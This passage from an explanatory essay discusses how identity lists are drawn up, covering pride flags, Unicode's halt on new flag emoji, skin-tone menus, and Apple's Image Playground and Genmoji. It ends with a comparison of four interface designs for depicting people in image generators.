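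A curator would do better to check whether the group itself uses a flag, at marches or in its organisations' materials, than to reject every flag with an obscure origin. Rejecting them all would exclude the asexual flag, which came from an online forum member known only as "standup". Checking for use would exclude the 2018 hoax and the Wikimedia design, but it favours groups that are large, long-established and free to march.

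A list can also include groups by merging them. The black and brown stripes of the Philadelphia flag stand for all communities of colour, and the Wikimedia design also includes intersex people, sex workers and disabled people. If a poster shows the Progress flag, a designer might leave out the transgender flag to save space because the Progress flag already includes its colours. Transgender people would then have no flag of their own on the poster. Even a poster with 40 flags shows no people. That is fine for a classroom quiz, but someone who asked for "every LGBTQ identity" may have wanted to see how people live, which flags can't show.

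### The Unicode Consortium's list

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that lets text, including emoji, pass between different phones and computers, has had to draw up such a list in public. According to its rules for proposals, it can never remove an emoji after encoding it.

Early Japanese phones had ten country flags, and when Unicode took them over, it had to explain why only those ten countries had one. It adopted an existing international list of country codes, so it didn't have to decide what counts as a country. Identity flags have no such list. Unicode added the rainbow flag in 2016 and the transgender flag in 2020. That year it also rejected a bisexual flag that the activist Tanner Marino had proposed, according to PinkNews' *Plans for a bisexual flag emoji have been rejected by Unicode Consortium* (2020).

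Jennifer Daniel chairs the subcommittee that reviews emoji proposals. In *Emoji Subcommittee Report Q4, 2021*, Daniel (2021) recommended that Unicode accept no more identity flags, because their designs keep changing and adding one identity "invites questions" about all the others. In March 2022, Unicode announced that it would no longer process proposals for any kind of flag, though a newly recognised country still gets one automatically. This rules out new pride flags, as Emojipedia's *Propose A New Emoji, But No More Flags* (2022) states.

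*The Past and Future of Flag Emoji* (Daniel, 2022) explains the reasons at more length, and some are stronger than others. One is that flags are the largest category of emoji, with more than 200, but by far the least used. The rainbow flag is an exception, with above-median use, so the average for flags is a poor guide to how popular another pride flag would be. The rainbow flag's use doesn't show that a bisexual flag would be popular either.

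The argument from changing designs is stronger for pride flags than for regional flags. Unicode doesn't specify what a flag emoji looks like, so font designers could redraw Martinique's emoji when it adopted a new flag in 2023. But they wait until a new design has official recognition, and nobody can give that to a new version of a pride flag.

The most persuasive reason for Unicode to stop adding flags is that every addition highlights who is still missing. A flag for Catalonia would look like favouritism unless Spain's other regions got one too. But stopping also permanently favours the groups whose flags got in before 2022, since Unicode can't remove the rainbow and transgender flags.

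People from the groups left out have asked for flags. Daniel acknowledges that people ask why there are no asexual, bisexual, pansexual or non-binary flags, and why Scotland and Wales have flags when Aboriginal Australians and Torres Strait Islanders don't. A petition for a Basque flag had more than 22,700 signatures by 2017, according to a set of proposals published by the Unicode Consortium (2017). Tibetan activists petitioned for a flag, drew a design and were told they couldn't have one, according to an article on the website of the Central Tibetan Administration, the Tibetan government in exile. Their case shows that anyone who borrows a list of countries also takes on its political disputes.

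Critics also object to how Unicode chooses emoji. One critic quoted by Quartz wants "more accountability for the Unicode committee" and notes that the dating app Tinder lobbied for the interracial couple emoji. Groups without corporate backing may find the process harder.

Daniel replies that rejecting a flag isn't a judgement on the people it represents, and that a permanent technical standard is a poor tool for recognising them. Unicode suggests using stickers instead, or combinations of coloured hearts, such as pink, blue and purple for bisexual people. It also planned pink, light blue and grey hearts, partly because these colours are common in gender and sexuality flags. People can give hearts a new meaning without a committee's approval, but only readers who know the colours will understand it.

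### Skin tones and couples

Unicode handles skin colour with a short menu. An emoji of a person or hand is yellow by default, and the user can choose one of five skin tones. Each new hand gesture adds five more versions. If each person in a couple can have any of the five tones, there are 25 combinations. With four types of couple (a man and a woman, two men, two women and a gender-neutral pair), one emoji can have up to 100 versions. Options such as a wheelchair or grey hair would add more.

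A user who picks a light-skinned woman and a dark-skinned man from the menu gets that couple every time, whereas Meta's generator kept producing two people of the same race when a text prompt asked for a mixed couple. But the menu's five tones differ mainly in lightness, and equally light skin can still vary in hue. An AI ethics researcher writing in Fortune (2024) makes a related complaint that bias audits typically sort skin only into light and dark and so miss other differences.

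Few of Unicode's limits apply to an image generator. A deployer can quickly revise its list of flags or skin tones, and additions don't make font files larger, but it still has to decide where to end the list.

### Image Playground and Genmoji

Apple has built menus into its image generators. In June 2024, it announced Image Playground, which makes pictures, and Genmoji, which makes custom emoji. Image Playground was to have only three styles: animation, illustration and sketch. According to Axios' *Apple has a style problem* (2024), such limits are meant to help people who aren't artists make something quickly and to make biased or ahistorical pictures less likely.

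The apps differ from most generators mainly in how they handle people. When a prompt involves a person, Image Playground asks the user to choose someone from their photo library or build an appearance from scratch, according to Tom's Guide's *I tested Apple Image Playground vs Google Pixel Studio*. Google's Pixel Studio accepted only text. A reviewer for Six Colors (2024) found younger and older women, young men and people of various racial groups among Image Playground's generic appearances. In Genmoji, the user picks a female, male or gender-neutral base emoji, then a skin tone. Users of Image Playground and Genmoji can also add a description in their own words.

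Letting users choose an identity from a menu removes much of the guesswork that produces skewed defaults. Someone who asks for a starship captain has already chosen who the captain will be, so the model doesn't have to infer what a captain looks like. But a user who starts from a photo chooses only the person, and the model has to infer skin tone, hair and age from the picture.

That inference can fail. iDownloadBlog's *Image Playground exhibits racial biases when generating AI images from prompts* (2025) reports that Jochem Gietema, a machine learning scientist, gave Image Playground a photo of his face and tried a series of prompts. In some results, his skin became much darker and his hair changed considerably. The article says Apple had allowed only cartoon faces in order to minimise bias. This case shows that the problem can occur even with a cartoon style and a user's own photo, but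 not how often it happens or who is most affected.

Complaints about age are weaker evidence, because the app may simply be bad at judging age. On the MacRumors forum, the user woolypants wrote that the app consistently gave a middle-aged couple grey hair and tired eyes. For another user, it made a father older and a mother younger, and turned a middle-aged sibling into a child.

Apple has since relaxed the limit on style. Its current Swedish-language guide for Mac users, *Skapa originalbilder med Image Playground på datorn*, mentions lifelike pictures, which it recommends only for adults, and says users can add up to three people from their photos. A wrong skin tone is harder to dismiss in a lifelike picture than in a cartoon.

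### Four designs compared

A deployer can let users describe identity only in free text, offer a fixed menu of identities, add an open field to the menu, or generate no images of people.

| Design | Who is excluded | Who is stereotyped | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Groups the model rarely draws unasked, and groups whose names lead to refusals | Groups whose names the model ties to certain clothes or objects | The user chooses the words, and the developer's data, rewriter and filters settle the rest |
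| Fixed menu | Anyone not listed | Anyone whose option has a single stock look | Whoever writes the menu |
| Menu with an open field | Nobody on paper, but the model may fail to draw what people type | Mainly people who have to use the field | The menu's author for listed groups, and the model for the rest |
| No people | Everyone | Groups whose homes, streets or objects appear | The deployer |

Users can name any identity in free text, but the pictures may be clichés. A later version of Alsudais's study covers 206 nationalities, five everyday activities and two models, DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, people wore traditional dress, sometimes where it was impractical. A menu of tested pictures could avoid that error, but 206 nationalities are too many to browse, and a list short enough to browse would leave most of them out.

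A menu of identities needs the right wording as well as the right groups. Ungless and colleagues recorded the gender of people in their survey with 12 listed options and an open field, "other", which seems an obvious compromise. But the list mistakenly offered "male" and "female" where the researchers had meant "man" and "woman", which refer more clearly to gender than to sex.

A survey, though, only has to store what someone types under "other", while an image generator has to draw it. If the model has little information about that identity, the person who typed it gets guesses and clichés, while people whose identities are on the menu get pictures that somebody has checked. The "other" field ends the formal exclusion, but the difference in quality remains. A deployer could reduce it by recording which identities people type most often and having those communities help design the next menu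 options, though people with the rarest identities would still wait longest.

The most drastic option is to draw no people at all, as Google did for about six months after the controversy over Gemini's historical pictures. This prevents images such as a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform or a blind woman wearing a blindfold. But users can't get any pictures of people, and stereotypes remain in the scenery, such as the kangaroos that prompt rewriting added to Australian scenes.

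The best design depends on the request. For a picture of one person, a few visible choices with an open field would work better than a long menu, because most users care about only one or two features. For the pride poster, accuracy matters more, so a menu of ready-made flags is better than flags the model draws. The system could show its list, name the versions it has chosen and call the result "20 pride flags" instead of "every pride flag". Users could upload any missing flags so the model wouldn't have to draw unfamiliar designs. They could also upload the 2018 hoax flag, so the deployer would still need someone to decide which flags it won't print.
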